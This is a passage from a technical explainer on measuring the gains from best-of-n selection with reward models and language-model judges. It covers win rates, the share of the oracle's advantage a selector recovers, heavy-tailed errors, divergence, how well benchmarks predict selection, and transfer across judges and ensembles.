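| Head-to-head win rate | The share of prompts on which the judge prefers the selected response to the baseline, with a tie counted as half |
| Change in win rate against a third model | The selected responses' win rate against another model, minus the baseline's win rate against that model |
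| Share of the oracle's advantage | The selector's mean score gain over random choice, divided by the oracle choice's gain over random choice |

The share of the oracle's advantage shows how much of the possible improvement the selector achieved. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, calls it recovery and gives an example in which random choice scores about 0.74 and the oracle choice 0.90. If a selector scores 0.78, then

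share = (0.78 − 0.74) / (0.90 − 0.74) = 0.04 / 0.16 = 25%.

The calculation averages the scores over all prompts before dividing. Calculating a separate share for each prompt would mean dividing by zero whenever all the responses to a prompt were equally good, because the oracle would have no advantage.

A different baseline also changes the share. If the greedy response scored 0.76 in this example, the selector would recover only 0.02 / 0.14, or 14%, of the oracle's advantage over greedy decoding. In the HumanEval results above, the better reward model recovered 50% of the oracle's advantage over an average sample but 11% of its advantage over the greedy response. When h is the selector's share with greedy as zero, and h₀ is the value for random choice on the same scale, the conversion is

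share with random choice as zero = (h − h₀) / (1 − h₀).

For the best reward model in JETTS, this gives (0.113 + 0.193) / 1.193, or about 26%. The conversion is approximate because the JETTS figures are averages of many separate ratios.

The share becomes unstable when there is little left to gain. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors on JETTS pools of ten responses. On GSM8K, its method reached 97.8%, a simpler language-model judge 97.7% and the oracle choice 97.9%. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so 0.1 points is about one question.

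A percentage can also compare two selectors. Zhao and Jun report how much more their reward model gains over random choice than another reward model does. If random choice scores 0.74, the other model 0.78 and theirs 0.79, the gains are 0.04 and 0.05, and the improvement is 0.01 / 0.04, or 25%. If the oracle scores 0.90, their model's gain is 31% of the oracle's.

When every answer is either right or wrong, the mean score is the accuracy, and the head-to-head win rate is exactly 50% plus half the gain in accuracy. The 21.3-point gain over sampling on GSM8K therefore corresponds to a win rate of 60.7%, and the 3.7-point gain over greedy decoding on HumanEval to 51.9%.

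With other scores, the same mean gain can correspond to different win rates. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 2-point lead on every prompt gives an expected win rate of 88%. A 4-point lead on half the prompts and no lead on the rest also averages 2 points, but the expected win rate is 74%. The selected response can even win most comparisons and have a lower mean score. If it is 0.1 points ahead on nine prompts and 2 points behind on the tenth, it wins 90% of the comparisons, but its mean score is 0.11 points lower.

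Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that win rate is often a better measure than mean score gain for open-ended tasks. Reward models learn only from comparisons, and doubling every score would double the mean gain without changing which responses are selected.

How close best-of-n comes to the best possible method also depends on the measure. Huang and colleagues found earlier that it falls short when the goal is a high mean reward. Sriraman and Block prove that for win rate, with a well-chosen n, no method using the same samples and reward model can do much better in the worst case. A rare response with an extreme score can change the mean a lot, but in a win rate it counts no more than any other response. Win rate is therefore suited to measuring how often users would notice an improvement. Mean scores or a separate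 count of serious failures are more informative about occasional disasters.

### A third model can hide or reverse the gain

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval compare every system with the same third model. This saves work because the same reference responses can be reused for every selector and baseline. But the change in win rate against the third model can differ greatly from the result of comparing the selected responses directly with the baseline's.

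| Prompt | Baseline | Selected response | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The selected response beats the baseline on four of the five prompts, a head-to-head win rate of 80%, and its mean score is 0.6 points higher. But its win rate against the third model is only 20%, compared with 40% for the baseline, because the baseline wins on prompts 4 and 5 and the selected response wins only on prompt 4. Selection improves the response on the first four prompts without changing any result against the third model, and it turns a win into a loss on the fifth.

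Even without such reversals, the size of the change depends on the third model's strength. If the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model and the gaps between the three systems are the same on every prompt, the odds multiply:

odds of selected beating third = odds of baseline beating third × odds of selected beating baseline.

If selected responses beat the baseline 60% of the time, their odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. Assuming selection multiplies the odds of beating any third model by the same 1.5, it raises the win rate from 50% to 60% against a model as good as the baseline, but only from 10% to 14.3% against one that the baseline beats 10% of the time. On this assumption, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's rise on AlpacaEval from 26.8 with greedy decoding to 31.2 with selection corresponds to a head-to-head win rate of about 55%. Real gaps vary between prompts, so a direct comparison with the baseline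 is more reliable.

### How to make the comparison fair

The judge should compare the selected response and the baseline on the same prompts, because some prompts get high scores whatever the chatbot writes. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 between prompts, but the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. With 500 prompts for each system, the gain has a standard error of 0.13 if the two systems get different prompts and 0.045 if they get the same ones. A gain of 0.1 would then be less than one standard error in the unpaired comparison but more than two in the paired one.

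A confidence interval should reflect the number of prompts, not the number of responses. Treating 16 responses to each of 500 prompts as 8,000 independent tests would make the interval too narrow. Landesberg used a bootstrap, which draws prompts at random with replacement to make a sample the size of the original set, keeping all the responses to each prompt together. It recalculates the result for each of 1,000 such samples, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

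The standard deviations in Song and colleagues' study measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again, but not how much they would vary with other questions. The choice of questions matters most for small benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 3.7-point gain over greedy decoding is a net lead of six problems, too few to establish a reliable advantage.

A language model that compares responses head to head should judge each pair in both orders. Suppose it prefers the selected response on 36% of prompts and the baseline on 24%, regardless of order, and picks whichever response comes first on the remaining 40%. The selected response would win 76% of the time if it always came first and 36% if it always came second. Using both orders, and counting contradictory verdicts as ties worth half a win each, gives a win rate of 56%.

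Researchers should also report the average length of the selected and baseline responses, since many judges favour longer ones. The baseline's length can depend on how it is generated. On AlpacaEval, Mistral-7B-Instruct's sampled responses were on average 15% longer than its greedy ones.

Finally, the judge should have had no part in the selection. Zhao and Jun, for example, scored their selections with two outside reward models. Even an outside judge's errors can make the oracle choice look too good. If four responses are equally good and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 1.03 points above the average. This inflates the oracle's advantage, so a selector's share of it looks too small. Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of ratings to identify the oracle choice and a second, independent set to score it.

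## What sets the size of the gain

When the same scoring rule picks the best of n responses and then compares it with a fresh sample, the picked response wins n/(n + 1) of the time, because each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to rank first. This holds for any rule that never produces ties, even one unrelated to quality, so this win rate doesn't measure quality. For example, a rule that prefers whichever response comes first alphabetically would give best-of-4 a win rate of 80% and best-of-64 a win rate of 98.5%, the same as a perfect reward model would.

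When measured by any judge other than the reward model, the gain depends on how many responses the chatbot writes, how much they differ in quality, and how well the reward model ranks responses to the same prompt.

### A simple model of the gain

Suppose the quality of a chatbot's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The selector's scores also follow a normal distribution, and their correlation with quality is r. The selector ranks the responses perfectly when r = 1 and does no better than random choice when r = 0.

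If a response scores z standard deviations above the average, its expected quality is r × σ × z above the average. Best-of-n returns the response with the highest score, so

expected gain = r × σ × mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for n = 2, 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. If a judge rates responses on a ten-point scale, σ is 1 point and r is 0.5, best-of-4 gains about half a point and best-of-64 about 1.2 points. Each fourfold increase in computation adds less than the one before.

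The win rate over a fresh sample follows from the same assumptions. Call the highest standardized score in the pool M. In units of σ, the selected response's expected lead is rM. The actual lead varies around that value with a variance of 2 − r², of which 1 comes from the fresh sample and 1 − r² from the part of the selected response's quality that the score does not predict. This gives

win rate = average of Φ(rM / √(2 − r²)),

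where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

| n | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 58.0% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 58.7% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 64.8% | 74.3% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| 64 | 69.4% | 80.9% | 90.2% | 98.5% |

A selector with r = 0.5 needs 64 responses to do about as well as a perfect selector does with four. Starting from four responses and r = 0.3, raising r to 0.5 helps as much as increasing the number of responses to 16.

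The win rate formula leaves out the quality spread σ because it assumes a judge who always notices which response is better, however small the difference. People are less reliable when two responses are close in quality, so with human judges a narrow spread reduces the win rate as well as the mean gain. If quality is measured on the Bradley-Terry scale, a perfect selector's best-of-4 beats a single response about 69% of the time when σ is 1 point and about 62% when σ is half a point.

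The oracle choice has r = 1, so its expected gain is σ × mₙ, and the selector's expected gain is r times that. The model therefore predicts that a selector with a correlation of 0.3 recovers 30% of the oracle's advantage over random choice, whatever the pool size. Researchers can check this prediction against real data.

The model also assumes that the responses are independent and that r and σ are the same for every prompt. If r and σ vary, the average gain is mₙ times the average of r × σ, which can be much lower than the average r times the average σ would give. Suppose r is 0.8 and σ is 0.2 on half the prompts, while r is 0.2 and σ is 1 on the other half. The selector then ranks responses most accurately on the prompts where they differ least in quality, so the average of r × σ is only 0.18, while the average r times the average σ is 0.30.

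### What heavy tails change

Under the normal model, more responses always help as long as r is above zero. But best-of-n returns the response with the highest score, and a very high score can come from either high quality or a large error. Which is more likely depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences when a score equals true quality plus an independent error and quality is limited to a fixed range. In a simple example, half of a chatbot's responses are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and the error has a scale of 1. The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is good under three error distributions.

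| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 73% | 66% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 73% | 55% |

If the reward model's errors are normally distributed, very large errors are so rare that a high score is strong evidence of a good response, and the evidence gets stronger as the score rises. With Laplace errors, very large errors are more common, and beyond a certain point a higher score adds no further evidence. With heavy-tailed Student-t errors, they are common enough to account for almost any high score. As the score rises, the chance that the response is good falls back towards 50%, the same as for a random response. The expected quality of the selected response therefore returns to the average as n grows.

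Heavy tails are harmful only when they are in the reward model's errors. If response quality has a heavy upper tail, so that the chatbot occasionally writes an exceptional response, a good selector gains more than the normal model predicts.

Normally distributed errors can also make selection fail if their size depends on quality. When the errors are largest for the worst responses, the highest scores eventually go to bad responses as n grows, and best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In one simulation where this happened, the selector still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, so high accuracy over all pairs doesn't rule out a failure among the highest scores.

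These failures seem to be uncommon in real pools of moderate size. Gui, Shao and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks from PPE, a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, each marked correct or incorrect. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses were less accurate than average. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. However, a pool of 32 responses cannot reveal errors that would rank first only in a much larger pool.

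*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used far larger pools, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. The gap between best-of-n and the oracle choice often widened as n grew. The normal model also predicts a widening gap, equal to (1 − r) × σ × mₙ, so the widening alone is not a sign of heavy tails. In some settings, though, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, which the normal model cannot explain.

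### How far selection moves the chatbot

Selection changes which responses users see, and a large change can affect more than quality. Let F again be the share of the chatbot's possible responses that score lower than a given response. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n × F^(n − 1). With n = 4, the highest-scoring response becomes four times as likely, a response in the middle of the range becomes half as likely, and one that scores higher than only 10% of the others becomes 1/250 as likely.

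Divergence (in full, Kullback-Leibler divergence) summarizes this change in a single number. It is the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over the responses that best-of-n returns. A divergence of zero means that users receive exactly the same mix of responses as before. For best-of-n,

divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. The limit is 0.19 for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 3.17 for n = 64.

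*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that this expression, which earlier work had used as an exact value, is an upper limit. The true divergence is lower when the chatbot has few different responses it can write. If it always writes the same response, selection changes nothing and the divergence is zero. For longer texts, where any particular response is very unlikely, the limit is close to the true value.

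*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n has nearly the highest win rate possible for a given divergence from the original model. The optimal method multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(cF), where F is the fraction of the original model's responses that score lower and c sets the strength of the preference for high scores. At the divergence of best-of-2, this method wins 67.6% of comparisons with a single response from the original model, while best-of-2 wins 66.7%. The difference is smaller for every other n.

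The near-optimality result assumes that the selector's ranking is the true ranking. A rule that ranked responses alphabetically would be nearly optimal in the same sense if people wanted alphabetical order. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to claims of near-optimality, arguing that best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the reward model.

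A low divergence limits unintended changes but does not measure them directly. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch compared best-of-8 with several ways of training a small model, Pythia-2.8b, on dialogue and summarization. They used the same public reward model to select responses and to judge the results. Best-of-8 had a high win rate and barely changed the average length of the responses. Some of the trained models reached similar win rates but wrote responses almost twice as long, and their estimated divergence did not reflect this difference in length.

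The multiplier also limits how often selection can return a response with a rare flaw, because no response can become more than n times as likely as it was. If one response in 1,000 contains a flaw that the reward model scores very highly, best-of-4 returns a flawed response at most 0.4% of the time and best-of-64 at most 6.2%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this protection depends on a limited n, because a logarithm grows slowly but has no upper limit.

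### A judge that agrees overall but selects poorly

The r in the normal model is a correlation computed across responses to the same prompt. Developers often check a selector with a global correlation instead, which pools the responses to all prompts. Landesberg measured both for the same selector and found a large difference.

The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the main test, each prompt had four responses: two from Llama-3.3-70B with the same instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model with 405 billion parameters. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100. The measure of quality was a reference score that came with the dataset. Landesberg took these scores as given and acknowledged that they are only a proxy for true quality, so the results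 show agreement with the reference, not directly with users.

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 globally but only 0.27 within prompts. Selecting by GPT-5's score recovered 21.0% of the oracle's advantage over random choice (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%). GPT-5 chose the response with the highest reference score on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

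The global correlation was higher because most of the variation was between prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The global correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts:

global r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.41 + 0.06 = 0.47.

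The other figures imply a correlation of 0.53 between prompt averages. GPT-5's ability to rank responses to the same prompt contributed only 0.06 to the global correlation. A judge that recognized which prompts tend to get poor responses, but chose between responses at random, would still have a global correlation of 0.41.

Ties were another problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses tied for first place on 99%. When GPT-5 and the reference scores each favored one of two responses, they favored the same one 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as half an agreement lowered this to 55.2%.

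Rescaling the scores could not help, because it leaves the order of the responses unchanged. Averaging five scores for each response reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Ties were probably not the main reason for the poor selection, because if GPT-5 could distinguish the better response and only lacked a fine enough scale, breaking most of the ties should have helped much more.

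The main remedy Landesberg tested was to show the judge two responses at once and ask which was better. The results depended heavily on the setting.

| Test | Judge | Separate scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best-of-4, 3,741 prompts with some pairs missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best-of-4, 100 prompts with every pair compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
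| Best-of-4, 40 prompts with every pair compared | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The percentages are shares of the oracle's advantage. In the first test, comparing pairs reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and almost tripled the share of that advantage recovered. But 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the total look better. In the two complete best-of-4 tests, comparing every pair used more than twice as many tokens as scoring each response separately and recovered less of the advantage.

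The two complete tests are small. GPT-5's result with separate scores was 79.8% on the 40 prompts but 21.0% in the main study, so the 40 prompts are very unlikely to be typical. The evidence supports pairwise comparison for choosing between two responses. For larger pools, developers would have to test it on their own prompts.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of oracle's advantage |
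|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The normal model predicts that the share recovered equals the correlation within prompts, and the actual shares differ from this by 3.5 percentage points on average. Using the global correlation instead would overestimate the share for every judge, by about 11 to 23 points. The global correlation does rank the five judges correctly, so it may be good enough for choosing among judges but not for estimating how much selection will gain.

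The study is limited as a test of best-of-n because its pools mixed models and instructions, so part of the gain could come from recognizing the better source. Landesberg ran one test with four responses from a single model, Llama-3.3-70B, using GPT-4.1-mini to select and GPT-5.2 as the reference. The correlation within prompts was 0.29, but selection recovered only 2.2% of the oracle's advantage, much less than the normal model predicts. The test had only 24 prompts, so the low recovery could easily be chance, but it suggests that a selector may do worse on the more similar responses that one chatbot produces.

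### How well benchmarks predict the gain

Reward model benchmarks traditionally report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response a higher score. In the normal model, pairwise accuracy depends only on r:

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.3 gives an accuracy of 60%, 0.5 gives 67% and 0.7 gives 75%. A reward model that looks only slightly better than a coin flip can therefore still produce a useful gain.

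Newer benchmarks are closer to best-of-n because they test whether the reward model can find the best of several responses. RMB introduced tests of this kind in 2024, and most examples in RewardBench 2, from 2025, have four responses. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) used both kinds of test. For each of 1,097 tasks, they had language models write four responses in different styles, then wrote prompts that each suited only one of the four. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suited a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suited a talk for teenagers.

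Among the 24 systems that Zhou and Li tested, the best conventional reward model had a pairwise accuracy of 70.0% but picked the right response out of four only 49.2% of the time. Most of this drop comes from having more responses to choose from, since the accuracy of random choice also falls from 50% to 25%. If scores are normally distributed and the right response has the same average lead over each of the others, a pairwise accuracy of 70% corresponds to picking the right one of four about 47% of the time. Zhou and Li took the drop as a sign that high pairwise accuracy does not necessarily lead to good selection, but across 15 of the systems, pairwise accuracy predicts selection on the same data very well, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two accuracies.

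How well a model selects responses is much harder to predict on other data. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and Chen and colleagues measured 81.1 for the language model Qwen3.5-27B. But on IF-RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can rank responses by how well they follow instructions, the Skywork model's average rank correlation was only 0.13, compared with 0.41 for Qwen3.5-27B. A developer who chose between them by RewardBench 2 score would have picked the one that was worse at judging instruction following.

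Benchmarks can also make selection look easier than it is. When Landesberg added the deliberately bad response to each Chatbot Arena pool, GPT-5 recovered 67.2% of the oracle's advantage, up from 21.0%, although its ability to rank the other four had not changed. In further tests with four responses per prompt, separate scoring recovered 86.7% of the oracle's advantage on 300 prompts from RewardBench 2 but only 31.8% on 512 mathematics problems from PPE. A score on one benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to the share a selector will recover elsewhere.

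PPE allows a more direct test because researchers can use its pools of 32 responses to measure accuracy and selection on the same tasks. Gui, Shao and colleagues split the prompts for each combination of reward model and task in two. They used one half to choose a maximum n and the other to check whether the limit helped. It clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. Ranking accuracy separated these cases from the rest with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its rank correlation with the size of the benefit was only 0.26, but that figure is hard to interpret because the limit made no difference in most of the tests. Ranking accuracy on the task at hand is therefore a good indicator of whether selection will be harmful, but these results do not show that it can predict the exact gain.

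The most reliable way to test a reward model is to sample several responses from the actual chatbot to each of a set of typical prompts, have a trusted judge rate them, and measure how well the reward model's scores correlate with those ratings within each prompt. A benchmark is more useful for ruling out weak reward models before that test.

### Differences between responses

Even a perfect selector gains nothing if every response is equally good. The quality spread σ depends on the task and on how the developer samples the responses. In the Chatbot Arena data, only 19% of the variance in reference scores was between responses to the same prompt. In the PPE mathematics data, where an answer is either right or wrong, the share was 70%. Chatbots often get the same mathematics problem right on some attempts and wrong on others, so selection can gain more there.

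Raising the temperature usually makes the responses more varied, but it can lower their average quality. Suppose a higher temperature doubles σ from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the average by 0.2, and the selector has r = 0.5. The wider spread adds 0.14 to the gain from selection with two responses, which is less than the 0.2 lost, but it adds 0.26 with four responses and 0.44 with 16. The best temperature therefore tends to rise with n, and a setting tuned for one response will often be too low for best-of-n.

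Variety among the responses helps only if it affects quality in a way the reward model can detect. Four responses that give the same advice with different jokes may look very different but be almost equally useful to the user. More variety in style can even reduce r if the reward model scores one style higher for reasons unrelated to quality.

### Strong chatbots and easy tasks

When answers are either right or wrong, the largest possible gain from selection depends on the chance p that a single response is right. At least one of n independent responses is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so selection can gain at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − p over a single response.

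| Chance that one response is right | Largest gain with n = 4 | Largest gain with n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.4 points | 71.5 points |
| 50% | 43.8 points | 50.0 points |
| 90% | 10.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 98% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |

A weak first response leaves more room for improvement, but the weakest chatbot does not always gain the most. With four responses, the possible gain is greatest when each response has about a 37% chance of being right. Below that, all four are wrong too often, and a weak chatbot needs more responses to benefit.

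The gain also depends on how much of this room for improvement the selector can use. In the tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct described earlier, the gain over an average sample was largest on HumanEval, where the model's accuracy was lowest. But the gain was larger on GSM8K than on MMLU-Redux, even though the model's starting accuracy was higher on GSM8K. The better reward model recovered about 63% of the oracle's advantage on GSM8K and 33% on MMLU-Redux, so low starting accuracy helped less where the selector was worse at picking out right answers.

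Better selection has almost no effect on a task that the chatbot has nearly mastered. Chen and colleagues' selector beat a simple language-model judge by an average of 2.3 points on three reward model benchmarks. But when the two chose among Qwen2.5-72B's responses to GSM8K, the difference was only 0.1 points, because both nearly matched the oracle choice.

A chatbot can be too good for selection to matter on one task and still benefit from it on a harder one. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the oracle choice for the same chatbot was still far better than any selector's choice, and the new selector improved only slightly on the simple judge. The new selector's clearest improvements were on HumanEval+, another programming test, and IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions.

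## Whether the gain survives when another model judges

Transfer is the share of the selecting reward model's gain that also appears when another judge scores the same responses. If both judges use the same scale,

transfer = other judge's mean score gain / selecting reward model's mean score gain.

For example, if selection raises the reward model's mean score by 2 points and the other judge's by 1.5, transfer is 75%. When the judges use different scales, a similar figure can be computed from win rates. The selecting reward model prefers its own best-of-4 choice to a fresh sample 80% of the time, which is 30 points above 50%. If another judge prefers that choice 65% of the time, which is 15 points above 50%, transfer is 50%.

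High transfer is reassuring only if the judge is independent of the reward model, because a judge with the same faults will confirm a gain that isn't real. The table lists judges roughly from least to most independent.

| Judge | What it has in common with the selecting reward model |
|---|---|
| The same reward model | Everything, so transfer is 100% by definition |
| A reward model retrained with another random seed | The pretrained model and the preference labels |
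| A reward model built on another pretrained model | The preference labels |
| A language model from another family | Tastes common to many judges, such as a liking for long answers |

This order can mislead, because a language model from another family is a poor check if the selecting reward model was trained on that language model's ratings.

### Reward models trained on the same preferences

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the most controlled test of transfer. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, using a different random seed each time to change both the starting weights and the sample of training text. They turned each pretrained model into a reward model five times with the same preference data, which gave them 25 reward models per size and task. The 25 were almost equally accurate. At the smallest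 size, they matched an average of 65.8% of human choices between summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

Each reward model then chose one of up to 64 summaries of a Reddit post, or one of up to 32 replies in a conversation with an assistant, and the other reward models of the same size scored the chosen response. The table gives the mean scores for a single response and for the response chosen from 64 summaries or 32 replies.

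| Task and size of reward model | One response | Selected, own score | Selected, same pretrained model | Selected, different pretrained model | Transfer to a different pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 0.599 | 1.991 | 1.914 | 1.708 | 80% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.785 | 2.907 | 2.744 | 2.348 | 74% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.673 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 76% |
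| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.662 | 2.267 | 2.139 | 1.910 | 78% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.727 | 2.291 | 2.134 | 1.962 | 79% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.588 | 2.293 | 2.097 | 1.963 | 81% |

With the smallest models, choosing the best of 64 summaries instead of taking a single one raised the selecting reward model's score by 1.39 points. The rise was 1.11 points, or 80% as large, when scored by reward models built on a different pretrained model, and 89% to 94% as large when scored by reward models that shared the selector's pretrained model. Scoring with a reward model retrained from the same pretrained model is therefore a lenient test, because both models get some of the same errors from that starting point.

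Transfer barely depended on the number of samples. With the largest reward models on summaries, it was 76% at both best-of-2 and best-of-64. The normal model from the previous section predicts this, because if two reward models have equally spread scores, transfer equals the correlation between their scores within a prompt for any n.

The reward models' estimates of the gain were much more similar than their choices of the best response. With 64 summaries to choose from, two of the largest reward models, built on different pretrained models, picked the same summary for only 26% of posts, compared with 1.6% by chance. Presumably several summaries in each pool were nearly as good as the best one, so picking a different summary reduced the gain only slightly.

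Eisenstein and colleagues also used a stronger judge, a reward model built on the larger T5-XXL. It was trained on the same preferences but matched 79.5% of human choices between summaries, compared with 71.4% for the 3-billion-parameter models. By this judge's scores, best-of-64 beat a single summary 68.5% of the time when one of the smallest reward models selected and 85.3% when one of the largest did. By the selecting models' own scores, it would have won 98.5% of the time. Transfer, measured as the share of the win-rate gain over 50% that remained under the stronger judge, was therefore about 38% for the smallest reward models and 73% for the largest.

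When the judge was the same size as the selector, transfer was slightly higher for the smallest reward models (80%) than for the largest (76%). The smallest models seem to have agreed with each other partly because they had the same limitations. A judge no better than the selector can therefore make a weak selector look as good as a strong one.

### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should remove some of the errors. Suppose five reward models score response A at 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and all five score response B at 1. The first model alone would pick A, but its high score may be an error. The mean score is 0.8 for A and 1 for B, so the ensemble picks B.

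Eisenstein and colleagues compared single reward models with ensembles of five. They combined the five scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes disagreement. A median or minimum only makes sense if the reward models share a zero point, which ordinary training does not ensure, so they added a small penalty during training that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The choice of formula made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The table shows the mean's win rates over a single response, with T5-XXL as the judge.

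| Task and size of each reward model | One reward model | Five from one pretrained model | Five from different pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (n = 64), 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue (n = 32), 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
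| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles built on different pretrained models did best in every row, with win rates 2.5 to 5.8 points higher than a single reward model's. On summaries, five models with 770 million parameters each did about as well as one model of similar total size, with 3 billion. A developer who has the resources for an ensemble should therefore also consider a single larger reward model.

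T5-XXL was trained on the same preferences as the selectors, so the researchers repeated the test for the largest reward models with PaLM 2 as the judge, a Google language model not trained on those preferences. PaLM 2 judged each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the majority verdict counted. It also preferred the ensembles' choices to those of single reward models on both tasks (p < 0.001). Ensembles built from different pretrained models were significantly better than those built from a single one for summaries, but not significantly different for dialogue.

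Combining scores cannot remove an error that every member makes. The researchers found such errors after using the reward models to train chatbots by reinforcement learning:

- About half of the assistant's replies became lists, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists.
- Summaries became twice as long and copied much longer passages from the post.
- In a third task, where the reward model checked summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

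The ensembles rewarded these habits just as their members did. The researchers' explanation is that the members' scores differ usefully on responses like those in their training data, but can all be wrong in the same way on responses unlike that data.

The figures for these habits come from trained chatbots, so they do not show how far best-of-n would go in the same direction, but it could go quite far. If 8% of a chatbot's replies were lists and a reward model always picked a list when it could, users would see lists 49% of the time with best-of-8 and 93% with best-of-32. Real reward models have weaker preferences and also respond to other qualities.

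Selection was safer than reinforcement learning when the reward model was poor. With one of the smallest reward models, best-of-64 summaries had a mean T5-XXL score of −0.24, while the best of five reinforcement learning settings scored −0.40 and the most aggressive scored −1.78. With one of the largest reward models, reinforcement learning did better, scoring 1.73 compared with 0.59 for best-of-64.

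### Chatbot responses judged by language models

Most tests with general chatbots use a language model as the judge. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model called UltraRM on GPT-4's ratings of chatbot responses and three existing preference datasets. UltraRM chose among up to 16 responses from UltraLM-13B to each AlpacaEval instruction, and GPT-4 compared the chosen response with one from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. UltraLM-13B won 76.5% of these comparisons when it generated a single response, 84.6% when UltraRM chose the best of 2 and 91.5% when it chose the best of 16.

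More than half of that 15-point gain came from adding a second response. The baseline, sampled at a temperature of 1 like the other responses, was also rather low. UltraLM-13B's official score on the AlpacaEval leaderboard was 80.7%, and best-of-16 beat that by 10.8 points.

In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) used their selector, Self-J, to choose among 32 responses from WizardLM-13B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate rose from 89.2% to 92.5% against text-davinci-003, and from 12.0% to 15.9% against the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo. They also list leaderboard results for PairRM, a pairwise ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, which chose among 16 responses from a 13-billion-parameter version of the chatbot Tulu 2.

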